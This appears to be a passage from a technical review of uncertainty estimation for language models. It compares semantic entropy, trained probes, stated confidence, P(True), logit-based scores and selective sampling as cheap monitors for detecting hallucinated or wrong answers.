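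The student did worse than both simple probes, so predicting a whole distribution didn't help with this task. Its advantage is that it can also score a particular answer by how much density it puts on that answer. These scores separated the model's answer from an answer to some other question very well (AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99), but barely separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones (0.52 to 0.62). The density seems to cover roughly the right region of meanings without much detail inside it. For example, the student would easily tell London from a chemical formula but might struggle to tell London from Cambridge.

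### How a student can beat its teacher

On TriviaQA, the student had a higher AUROC than teacher dispersion on four of the seven models. The largest gain was on Llama 3.2 3B, from 0.666 to 0.737. This seems odd because the student learned about spread only from samples like the teacher's.

Part of the answer is probably chance variation in the samples. Suppose a hundred questions have similar hidden states, and the model gives its leading answer to each with probability 0.98. With 32 samples per question, all the samples will agree on about 52 questions, and the other 48 will each have at least one stray answer. Teacher dispersion then ranks the 52 as more certain, although the leading answer has the same probability for all hundred. A student trained on many such questions can't predict where the stray answers will fall, so it gives all of them about the same entropy. Training averages over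 questions, which removes noise that the teacher could remove only by drawing more samples.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues describe a related effect they call smoothing. When every sample agrees, teacher dispersion is zero, even if the shared answer is wrong. The student's estimate, however, varies smoothly with the hidden state. If a question on which the model repeats a mistake resembles questions on which its answers vary, the student will assign it fairly high entropy, which may reveal the mistake.

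In that case the student catches the error because it predicts some spread when the actual spread is zero. A perfect copy of the teacher would have missed the error. Beating the teacher at error detection is therefore poor evidence that the student has recovered the answer distribution, since it may instead have learned which questions are hard.

The student's win also depends on compressing the answer vectors to 16 dimensions, which makes its task easier but discards detail that helps the teacher. With 128 dimensions, teacher dispersion averages 0.757 and the student 0.703. The student's figures come from the best of many designs for each model, while the average over all designs at 16 dimensions was only about 0.66. Semantic entropy, computed from samples of the same models, reached 0.804. So a student can beat a crude summary of the samples, but on TriviaQA it scored well below semantic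 entropy, the best one.

### Teaching a model to state its chance of being right

Correctness can also serve as the target for verbal confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune the language model itself. For each training question, the model writes one answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100. A grader marks the answer as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). Instead of using only the confidence the model wrote, the method takes the probability qᵢ that the model gave to every possible confidence i, and computes

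loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)², summed over i from 0 to 100

This is the Brier score, averaged over the confidences the model might have stated. If an answer has probability η of being right, the expected loss for stating confidence p is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the loss is smallest when p is as close as possible to η. Spreading probability over several confidences puts some of it on values with higher loss, so the ideal model puts all its probability on the confidence nearest to its true chance of being right.

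Single right-or-wrong grades can teach a model to output a confidence of 60% through the same averaging that works for the student. If the model is right on 60 of 100 training questions that it cannot distinguish, a confidence of 60% minimises its total loss on them.

Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. On new HotpotQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error fell from 0.480 to 0.041. On four other question sets, its average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.66. Both are clear improvements from a weak start, but many errors still go undetected at an AUROC of 0.66.

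Most of the gain didn't require changing the language model. A classifier on Llama's final hidden state, initialized with the model's output weights, had an average AUROC of 0.656 over the five question sets, compared with 0.674 for the fine-tuned model. On HotpotQA the two were almost equal. Fine-tuning also slightly reduced Llama's accuracy on every set, by as much as four points on one, whereas adding a classifier doesn't change its answers.

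Li and colleagues object to training the stated confidence to match the agreement among samples, because sampling adds computation and random noise. The added computation can be large, since one earlier method they compare with used 100 responses for each of 90,000 questions. The noise objection is less convincing, because a single right-or-wrong grade is also a noisy target. A better objection is that a predictor trained on agreement will copy the model's errors, such as consistent overconfidence about sport, while one trained on grades can correct them.

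Training on grades requires correct answers to questions like those the system will face. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics instead of HotpotQA, its AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.682 to 0.598, and its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.041 to 0.231. Training on spread requires no correct answers, so the questions can come from the system's own traffic. Correctness looks like the better target on current evidence if good labels are available for similar questions. Otherwise, spread is a sensible substitute, and it may cope better when the questions change, though the experimental results on that are mixed.

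### Average spread and the spread of one question

A predictor can score well by recognising a question's format without using its specific content. Kossen and colleagues found that entropy was suspiciously easy to predict on BioASQ, a biomedical question set, even from the earliest layers of Llama-2-7B. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they allow few different answers, so recognising the format was probably enough to predict low entropy.

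Suppose, as a made-up example, that half the questions are yes-or-no and 80% of those have low entropy, while the other half are open and 80% of those have high entropy. A probe that detects only the format has an AUROC of 0.80 for predicting high entropy. If we pair each high-entropy question with each low-entropy one, the probe ranks 64% of the pairs correctly and ties on another 32%, which count as half. Within either format, its AUROC is 0.5. To show that a probe predicts how much the sampled answers to an individual question vary, researchers would need to test it among questions of the same kind.

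Phillips, Wu and colleagues measured something close to this, the rank correlation between the student's entropy and teacher dispersion over 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Averaged over 16 student designs, it was 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B. These figures are low, even allowing for sampling noise in the teacher's score, which would keep a perfect student below 1. The student beat its teacher by the most on Llama 3.2 3B, which fits the suspicion that it had learned something other than spread. For Qwen3 4B, giving the student hidden states from more layers made the match worse, perhaps because 4,000 questions were too few to train on the larger input.

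The predictors are even less accurate on new kinds of questions. Piskorz and colleagues tested their intervals on real series such as birth and passenger counts. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the model's samples contained 88.5% when the training data included other series from the same collections, 82.1% when it included none from those collections, and 67.7% when it was entirely synthetic. The predictor therefore erred in the dangerous direction for a monitor, making the model look more certain than it was.

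The students' AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on average when Phillips, Wu and colleagues trained them on TriviaQA and tested them on MMLU, or the reverse. Those tested on MMLU scored 0.57 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Teacher dispersion scored higher in all six comparisons, though by only 0.001 in one. It doesn't depend on training questions because it is computed from fresh samples for each question.

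## Errors that repeat in every sample, and disagreement that is not error

A model can give the same wrong answer in every sample, or several different answers that are all right. Even a perfect predictor of sampling results would therefore miss some wrong answers and flag some right ones. More samples don't help in either case, because they reduce only estimation error, not model error.

The table shows the four possible cases, with made-up counts for 1,000 questions.

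| Samples | Answer | Example | Questions | A monitor that flags disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Right | the capital of France | 600 | passes it, correctly |
| Agree | Wrong | a common misconception | 100 | passes it, wrongly |
| Differ | Right | one of several suitable drugs | 100 | flags it, wrongly |
| Differ | Wrong | a guess at an obscure birthplace | 200 | flags it, correctly |

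The samples agree on 600 of the 700 right answers (0.857) and on 100 of the 300 wrong ones (0.333), so the monitor's AUROC is (1 + 0.857 − 0.333) / 2 = 0.76. If a better model always answers half of the 200 questions with unstable errors correctly and changes nothing else, accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But the AUROC falls to (1 + 0.875 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.69, because repeated errors now make up half of all errors instead of a third.

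Semantic entropy is zero on every question where all samples agree, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5. Experiments are needed only to find out how many such questions there are.

### How often models repeat themselves

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, studies response homogenization, the tendency of a trained model to give the same answer in nearly every sample. Liu drew ten samples for each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten samples fell into one group. The rate was 46% with three samples and 40% with seven or ten, so drawing more samples made little difference.

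The share of questions with a score of zero depends heavily on how answers are grouped. The 40% comes from grouping answers that share enough pairs of adjacent characters, and grouping by embeddings gave 79%. On the first 200 questions, the character method gave 28.5%, while mutual entailment, which semantic entropy normally uses, gave 6% to 9%, depending on the model that judged entailment.

Semantic entropy with mutual entailment still had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.51 on those 200 questions. Liu attributes this to uniform answers, but that can't be the main cause if more than 90% of the questions had several answer groups. The entailment models may have split paraphrases into separate groups, which would add noise to the entropy. Disagreement may also have little to do with truth on questions chosen to elicit misconceptions.

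Liu's main evidence about the cause is a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-14B on the same 200 questions. Before alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, the sampled answers formed a single group for 1.0% of questions. Afterwards, they did so for 28.5%, and the average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58. Alignment training clearly made the answers more alike, but perhaps more in wording than in meaning, because these figures come from the character method, which would put two rambling replies that make the same claim in separate groups.

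The single-group rate also depends on the length limit. These answers were limited to 40 tokens, and when Liu raised the limit to 200, the rate on 50 questions fell from 32% to 8%.

Other model families had much lower rates by the same method, 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. But Mistral's rate was 78% when measured with embeddings on 50 questions, so the differences between families may partly reflect wording. In a family with public versions from each stage of training, the rate rose from 0.0% for the base model to 1.5% after training on example conversations and 4.0% after preference training. In another family, it was only 0.5% at the end of training. Nakkiran and colleagues also saw agreement lose its calibration after preference training in a Mistral model.

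### Repeated errors and model size

A single group is a problem only when the answer is wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted only wrong answers. They call a model's wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science questions. As model size increased, the number of errors that varied between samples fell sharply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

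As the made-up example above shows, if larger models mostly remove the unstable errors, agreement between samples misses a growing share of the errors that remain. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) reports scores that fit this pattern. On TriviaQA, the best sampling score had an AUROC of 0.810 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.653 for GPT-4o and 0.655 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best token-probability scores fell by a similar amount, so the errors of stronger models may also be harder to detect for other reasons.

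Tan and colleagues then compared several detectors on each type of error. For each of four models and both question sets, they built one test with only self-consistent errors and another with only varying errors. The two tests had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right answers. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
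|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True), one answer shown | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy has an AUROC below 0.5 because of how the test works. Every self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible value, while the samples sometimes differ on right answers. If the samples agree on a fraction *a* of the right answers, those answers tie with the errors and the rest have higher entropy, so the AUROC is *a*/2. With *a* = 0.92, that gives 0.46.

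P(True) is worse than semantic entropy at detecting errors that vary between samples, but much better at detecting errors that repeat in every sample, even though it needs only one short judgement. If the two methods measured the same quantity and differed only in compute, the same method should do better on both kinds of error. This reversal is some of the clearest evidence that judging an answer measures something other than the spread of answers.

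*Position*, a paper that likens current uncertainty methods to unsupervised clustering, argues that most of them measure internal consistency rather than factual truth. That criticism is fair for semantic entropy but too strong for the probes, which learn from graded answers. Even so, every detector did worse on repeated errors. P(True) can also fail badly on misconceptions. In Liu's TruthfulQA test, its AUROC was 0.427, and the model judged 90% of its answers true when only 42% were right.

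### Reading logits when the answers agree

When ten samples give the same answer, their token probabilities can still differ from one question to the next. Pawar and colleagues used this difference to catch some errors that semantic entropy missed. Liu tested a simpler score, token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, averaged over one greedy answer. On questions where all the sampled answers fell into a single group, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603.

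That is a weak signal, and it was no stronger across TruthfulQA as a whole. Liu reports an AUROC of 0.520 over all questions in one analysis and 0.599 in another, where a small Llama model graded the answers. High token entropy went with wrong answers, as it should, in half of the 24 subject categories, but with right answers in the other half.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use logits instead of the probabilities computed from them. Converting logits into probabilities keeps the differences between the logits but discards their overall level. With two possible tokens, logits of 20 and 15 give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, and so do logits of 10 and 5. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level is informative, because logits tend to be higher on material that resembles the training data.

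Their score for a group of answers with the same meaning is

energy = −(1/K) × Σ (average logit of the tokens in sample s), summed over the samples s in the group

where K counts all the samples, including those outside the group. Lower energy means more confidence. If every sample has an average logit of 20, a group of all ten has an energy of −20 and a group of six has −12, so agreement still counts. But a unanimous answer with an average logit of 14 gets −14, and the score can therefore tell it apart from a unanimous answer at −20.

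Ma and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and ERNIE, a 21-billion-parameter model from Baidu, on TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA.

| Model and questions | Share wrong when all samples agree | AUROC of energy when all agree | AUROC of semantic entropy, all questions | AUROC of energy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.667 | 0.716 | 0.761 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 | 0.696 | 0.748 |
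| ERNIE, Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.589 | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 | 0.751 | 0.810 |

When Qwen's sampled answers to a Chinese question all agreed, they were right only slightly more than half the time. Energy scores higher than semantic entropy in every row, but with scores between 0.59 and 0.67 on the unanimous answers, it still misses many errors.

Ma and colleagues compared energy only with semantic entropy, not with ordinary token probabilities, so their experiment can't show whether the level of the logits mattered or whether any token-level score would have helped as much. Liu's 0.603 from a single pass falls in the same range, though on other questions. Ma and colleagues did find that averaging over a group of samples worked better than using one answer's energy, so the extra samples seem to help.

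They also acknowledge a theoretical weakness. The training loss depends only on probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit leaves it unchanged. Training therefore doesn't directly make the logits' overall level track knowledge, and any link comes from side effects such as how training begins and how it restrains the weights.

Logit-based scores can rank answers differently even when there is only one group, contrary to Liu's claim that their rankings must be identical. A token with probability 0.6 has the same log-probability however the remaining 0.4 is distributed, but the entropy at that step is 0.67 nats if one other token has all of it and 1.23 nats if four other tokens share it equally. Different scores could therefore catch different errors, so they are worth comparing on the same answers.

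### Asking a second model

Chauhan sorts wrong answers by agreement across samples and by token probability. If a model repeats a wrong answer but gives its tokens low probability, logit confidence can catch the error. The logit remedies should stop working when the model repeats a wrong answer with high probability, because both signals then suggest that the answer is right. Chauhan calls such errors "entrenched" and argues that only a judge with different training can detect them.

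Different models seem to repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error. But the Llama model is five times as large and would get many of those questions right anyway, so the overlap between two equally strong models is probably higher.

Their cross-model check gives the question and the first model's answer to a second model, which only reads them. A probe on the second model's hidden state estimates whether the answer is wrong, and the final score combines this with a probe on the first model:

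score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

Tan and colleagues chose λ on separate validation questions. The check raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes came from the other question set, and from 0.81 to 0.86 when they came from the same one.

Some of this gain comes from using a more knowledgeable model. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, that model's own probe scored 0.825 alone. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one instead raised it to 0.879. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe alone scored 0.874.

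The check can still use less compute than sampling. In the units used earlier for grouping, tokens times billions of parameters, a 14-billion-parameter model uses 47 × 14 = 658 units to read a 20-token question and a 27-token answer. An 8-billion-parameter model uses 2,160 to write ten 27-token samples. But a 70-billion-parameter model uses 3,290 units to read the same question and answer, more than the 1,890 a 7-billion-parameter model uses to write ten samples, though reading is faster than writing.

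*Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes sampling from several models of similar size instead. It adds a score that measures how much less similar the answers are across models than within each model. If one model always outputs London and another always outputs Cambridge, each looks certain when sampled alone, but the score is high.

A second model helps only if it has information the first lacks. Chauhan had several models judge each answer. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written none of the answers. For Llama-3-8B's answers, the best judge beat the best sampling and token scores on all three sets of answerable questions. For GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's, no judge beat the better of those scores on any of the three sets. These results don't separate repeated errors from other errors, so a judge might still have caught more of the repeated ones.

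On 500 questions with no known answer, every approach failed, and the best scores of each kind had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.59 across the three models. The models often gave the same confident, made-up answer in every sample, and the judges lacked the same knowledge. A probe on Llama's final layer also fell to chance, while one on a middle layer kept a weak signal. Chauhan suggests sending such questions to a refusal step before scoring.

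### Questions with several right answers

The opposite failure occurs when samples differ although none of them is wrong. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare two medical questions. The first asks which hormone someone with type 1 diabetes lacks, and the only answer is insulin. The second asks which drug someone with type 2 diabetes might take, and metformin, a sulfonylurea or a DPP-4 inhibitor would each be correct. A model that names different drugs in different samples may know the subject well.

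They describe the right answers to a question by a distribution p\*, and the model's answers by p. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

−Σ p\*(a) ln p(a) = −Σ p\*(a) ln p\*(a) + Σ p\*(a) ln (p\*(a) / p(a)), summed over the answers a

The first term on the right is the entropy of the correct answers, which more knowledge can't reduce. The second is the model's error, which a monitor should detect. When only one answer is correct, the first term is zero and the second is −ln p(correct answer). If p is spread widely, every answer gets little probability, including the correct one. High entropy therefore guarantees a large error, which is why semantic entropy works on ordinary trivia.

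That guarantee disappears when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model gives three drugs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.03 nats. If the right answers have the same distribution, the model's error is zero. If only the third drug is right, the error is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. The samples look the same in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that such a pair of cases exists for every answer distribution p, so no score computed from p alone can distinguish a model's ignorance from a question with several right answers.

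To test this, they estimated p\* for about 3,000 questions by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject. When the question asked for a princess in the film *Frozen*, Elsa had 188 mentions and Anna 91, so p\* was 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. They checked how well each score ranked questions by the model's error, using a measure that works like AUROC. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA but only 0.52 to 0.67 on the two sets of questions with several answers. Probes on the last token of the question did little better on those two sets, at 0.56 to 0.65, so replacing samples with a single pass doesn't solve the problem.

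These numbers don't measure how well a monitor catches wrong answers. A model that always answers Elsa has a large error by this definition because it never says Anna, even though its answer is always right. Counts of mentions are also a strange standard for medicine, where the most discussed drug isn't necessarily the most suitable one. The measured collapse depends on these counts, though the proof does not.

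In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) compare error rates on clear and ambiguous questions. One ambiguous question is what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, which could mean an anagram or dyslexia. Error rates rose strongly with semantic entropy on clear questions but were similar at low and high entropy on ambiguous ones.

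Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a standard test, are ambiguous. If a question has two good answers and the reference lists only one, graders will mark some valid answers wrong, which probably makes disagreement look like a better error detector than it is.

The harm from ambiguity may depend on its source. *MAQA* (2024) found that AUROC fell much more on questions that call for several answers than on questions with unclear wording. Most of the unclear questions still ask for one answer, so a model may settle on one reading and answer consistently. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidence from samples was better calibrated than likelihood on ambiguous questions, so ambiguity is not a reason to prefer a single likelihood.

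Their own remedy is to estimate whether a question is ambiguous and adjust the score. They train one error predictor on clear questions and another on ambiguous ones, then weight the two by the estimated probability â that the question is ambiguous:

predicted error = (1 − â) × clear-question predictor + â × ambiguous-question predictor

Using information about ambiguity improved error prediction for every model family and uncertainty score tested, in some cases by more than 10 points on a measure of how well a system withholds wrong answers. But ambiguity is hard to estimate. On a set of naturally ambiguous questions, the spread of Llama-3.1-8B's samples identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of only about 0.54. A classifier on a hidden state from the middle of the network reached 0.73 on the same set, but only 0.56 on TriviaQA.

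## Choosing a cheap uncertainty monitor for deployment

No confidence score catches every kind of error, and operators can compute only the scores that their access to the model allows. Every interface returns text, and some also return token probabilities. Hidden states are usually available only to operators who run the model themselves.

Commercial interfaces differ in which token probabilities they return, if any. *Trust in One Round* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-4o's interface as returning only text, yet Chauhan computed token-probability scores for GPT-4o. Pawar and colleagues got probabilities from GPT-5.4, but for only one candidate token at each position. Operators therefore need to check the documentation for the exact model, including whether any probabilities cover the reasoning trace or only the final answer.

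*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors across all three levels of access, using 17 datasets that ranged from trivia to summaries, code and tool calls. Four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters generated answers for all 17 datasets, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so for seven. Every detector scored the same answers, which GPT-4o-mini had graded, and the sampling detectors shared five extra samples per question. The table averages the published AUROCs for six of the scores.

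| Access | Score | Extra tokens per answer | AUROC, four smaller models | AUROC, 70B model, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Stated confidence | 3 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Text | Similarity to five samples | 224 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Token probabilities | Average token log-probability | 0 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Token probabilities | P(True), after a short evaluation | 68 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Token probabilities | Semantic entropy, five samples | 224 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
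| Hidden states | Trained probe (MIND) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The probe had an advantage because its training data came from the same datasets as the test. The weaker scores also look better than they are, because Li, Fang and colleagues used the test answers to decide whether a high score should count as a warning or as reassurance. As a result, no AUROC in their results is below 0.50. Anyone deploying a live monitor has to choose that direction in advance.

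Semantic entropy's last place probably reflects how it was computed. On school mathematics it scored between 0.51 and 0.62, while a simple comparison of wording across the same samples scored between 0.69 and 0.82. The version tested weights each sample by its total likelihood, so a sample with a log-likelihood of −20 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with −30. With long solutions, a single sample can take nearly all the weight and push the entropy close to zero even if the other samples disagree. The evaluation also leaves out self-consistency, the usual score for mathematics. These results are a good reason to first try scores that need little compute, but they are weak evidence against sampling in general.

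### With text only

The best-supported option is to ask the model to state its confidence after it answers, following any reasoning it does anyway. This takes only a few tokens. If there is enough compute for a second sample, averaging the stated confidence with the agreement between the two samples works even better, as Del and colleagues showed.

Stated confidence seems to work better with larger models. On the seven datasets that both Llama models answered, its average AUROC was 0.68 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.71 for the 70-billion-parameter one, while the average for similarity to five samples fell from 0.74 to 0.67. The known weakness of stated confidence is that models give nearly the same high number to many answers, including wrong ones.

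Another approach is to have a separate model read the finished answer. Yang and colleagues call their version a structural signal and describe it as a measure of how stable a model's hidden states are. The hidden states come from BERT, a much older and smaller language model that reads the answer, rather than from GPT-4o, which writes it. Seventy numbers describe how smoothly BERT's hidden states change from token to token and how widely they spread. A classifier trained on graded answers combines these numbers with an embedding of the text.

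| AUROC | FEVER (general claims) | SciFact (scientific claims) | WikiBio (biographies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural features alone | 0.573 | 0.460 | 0.543 |
| Text embedding alone | 0.682 | 0.255 | 0.683 |
| Both | 0.683 | 0.335 | 0.686 |

On FEVER and WikiBio, the structural features added almost nothing beyond the embedding. On SciFact, the combined score ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not, so a monitor using it would do worse than chance. Yang and colleagues report that their method has about one-fifth the delay of the SelfCheckGPT baseline, but they ran SelfCheckGPT on a single answer, so the result doesn't show how their method compares with sampling.

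A monitor can even score a question before the model answers it. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, train a small network to predict, from an embedding of the prompt, an uncertainty score that normally requires generating text. With Qwen3.5-4B on questions about news articles, this prompt-only score had an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.761 for semantic entropy. Switching to a different embedding model lowered the prompt-only AUROC to 0.632.

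A prompt-only score is useful for routing, since a system can send a doubtful question to a stronger model before the weaker one generates an answer. But the score is the same whether the model's answer is good or bad. Training the network on graded answers worked better than training it on the uncertainty score, and grading requires only the model's text.

### With token probabilities

For short answers, the average token log-probability is the obvious score to try first. It requires no extra generation, and in OpenHalDet it did better on average than any of the sampling scores. It was also somewhat useful on school mathematics, where the models wrote out their working, with an average AUROC of 0.71 across the four smaller models. This result doesn't show that it works on traces of thousands of tokens, where the probability of the final answer mostly reflects the text just before it.

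P(True) did slightly better overall but needs another call to the model. In OpenHalDet, the model wrote about 68 tokens of evaluation before its verdict. For 100 answers from the smallest Llama model, P(True) took 174 seconds, log-probabilities took 4.5 seconds, and most sampling methods took about 435 seconds. P(True) is a sensible choice when some errors repeat in every sample, though it can fail badly on common misconceptions.

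### With hidden states or weights

A probe trained on graded answers is the best-supported option for operators who run their own model, especially if the model writes long answers. A long answer can mix correct and invented details, so a single score for the whole text isn't much help.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. To get training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark each name, date, citation or similar detail as supported or not. The simplest probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at each token, and each detail gets the score of its highest-scoring token. A more powerful version also trains adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the language model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

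| Answers | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers, absent from training | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics, absent from training | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes have a large lead on long answers, and it held on a subject that was not in the training data. On shorter tasks, the simple probe did not always score highest. With Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy beat it on trivia (0.938 vs. 0.918), and semantic entropy was slightly ahead on mathematics (0.852 vs. 0.845).

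These results show that an operator who can pay for labels once may not need to pay for samples on every question. They don't show that one pass contains more information than several samples, because the probes learned from about 25,000 answers labelled with the help of web search, whereas semantic entropy used no labels. The labels were also imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in a separate test the labelling process caught 81% of errors planted by the researchers but wrongly marked 16% of unchanged details as errors.

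Even with an AUROC of 0.905, a monitor would make frequent mistakes in use. With a cut-off that flagged 10% of the correct details, the adapter probe caught 72% of the invented ones in long factual answers. If an answer contains 40 details and four are invented, the monitor would flag about three invented details and three or four correct ones. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop the model mid-answer on SimpleQA, they could not reduce false answers meaningfully without losing about half of the correct ones. They consider the method not yet reliable enough for production. Training on long answers also matters, because probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones.

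Unlike a linear probe, an adapter can change what the model writes. Penalizing such changes during training largely solved this problem, with an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Probes can also help when the interface returns only text. Obeso and colleagues had one open model read another's answers and scored them with the reader's probe. AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the answering model's own probe scored them. An operator could therefore use an open model to check a commercial model's answers, with one reading pass. Larger readers did better, and answers from larger models were harder to check, so a small reader may miss many of a frontier model's errors.

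Two other methods need access to the model's internals, and the evidence for them is thinner. Zhu and colleagues compute a score called Logit Magnitude from an unfinished answer, which requires the raw logits, not just the probabilities. They score each token using its largest positive logits, then average the highest token scores to get the answer's score. The model stops writing when no new token has ranked among the highest-scoring ones for a set number of steps.

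With Qwen3.5-4B, stopping early barely changed the AUROC on conversational questions (0.791 against 0.793) or news questions (0.750 against 0.751). But it reduced the average length only from 19.4 to 16.3 tokens on the conversational questions and from 15.7 to 11.7 on the news questions. The savings could be much larger on long answers, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

They treat a larger magnitude as a sign of uncertainty, while Ma and colleagues treat high logits as a sign of confidence. Both groups report good results, so an operator should use graded answers to check whether a high score means uncertainty or confidence. The method also failed with a Llama 3 model on questions about medical records, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated logits.

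Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, measure how much the probability of an answer would change if the model's weights were slightly different. If g is the gradient of the average token probability with respect to the weights, and Σ describes how uncertain the weights are and how their errors go together, then

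variance of the probability ≈ gᵀΣg

Nobody can compute Σ for a large model, so Grünefeld and colleagues assume that every weight is equally and independently uncertain. The variance is then proportional to ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute. They combine it with p(1 − p), where p is the average token probability.

Computing the gradient was 46 to 107 times faster than baselines that drew five or ten samples. These timings exclude generating the answer itself, which every method must do. With Llama 2, ten samples took about 10.7 seconds and the gradient took 0.12, so if generating the answer takes about a second, the whole process is about ten times faster with the gradient.

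Averaged over four models, the combined score had a modest AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA and 0.61 on TriviaQA. P(True), with five samples shown, reached 0.69 on TriviaQA. Without the gradient, p(1 − p) scored 0.60 on both datasets. The gradient added 0.03 on TruthfulQA and 0.01 on TriviaQA, a small gain given that it requires a backward pass through the whole model.

### Sampling only the doubtful answers

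A system can use one pass for some questions and many samples for others. In *Learning When to Sample* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model finishes one reasoning trace before the system decides whether to generate more. After each sentence of the trace, the system records the probability of each answer option, the token entropy and features of the text, such as the number of hedging words. A small network uses this sequence to estimate the chance that the answer is right. If the estimate falls below a cut-off, the system draws more traces and takes a vote.

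The experiments covered five open models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The method used 71.7% fewer tokens than always drawing ten traces, and accuracy fell by 0.41 percentage points. Compared with a method that stops sampling once enough traces agree, it used 36.6% fewer tokens, and accuracy was 0.31 points lower. In a test with one model, using the text features alone took 13% more tokens than using the full set, with nearly the same accuracy, so a text-only version seems feasible. But the experiments measured only the accuracy of the final answers, not how well the system flagged the remaining errors.

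The same idea can reduce the compute a monitor needs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a single-pass score flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The system draws four extra samples for each flagged answer and checks whether they agree with it. This check keeps the flag on 80% of the flagged wrong answers and 30% of the flagged right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
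|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the single-pass score | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Still flagged after sampling | 28 | 57 | 85 |
| Passed to users | 22 | 893 | 915 |

Drawing four extra samples for each of the 225 flagged answers takes 900 generations, compared with 9,000 for drawing nine extra samples for every answer. Sampling raises the share of flags that are real errors from 16% to 33%, and users see wrong answers 2.4% of the time instead of 5%. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, review time falls from nearly 19 hours to about seven.

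The calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently among right answers and among wrong ones, so the 80% and 30% rates are the same for flagged answers as for answers in general. This may not hold in practice, because the model could have both low confidence and scattered samples on a hard question that it happens to get right. If sampling kept half of the false flags instead of 30%, 123 answers would remain flagged, and only 23% of them would be wrong. Operators should therefore test the sampling check on answers that the single-pass score has already flagged.

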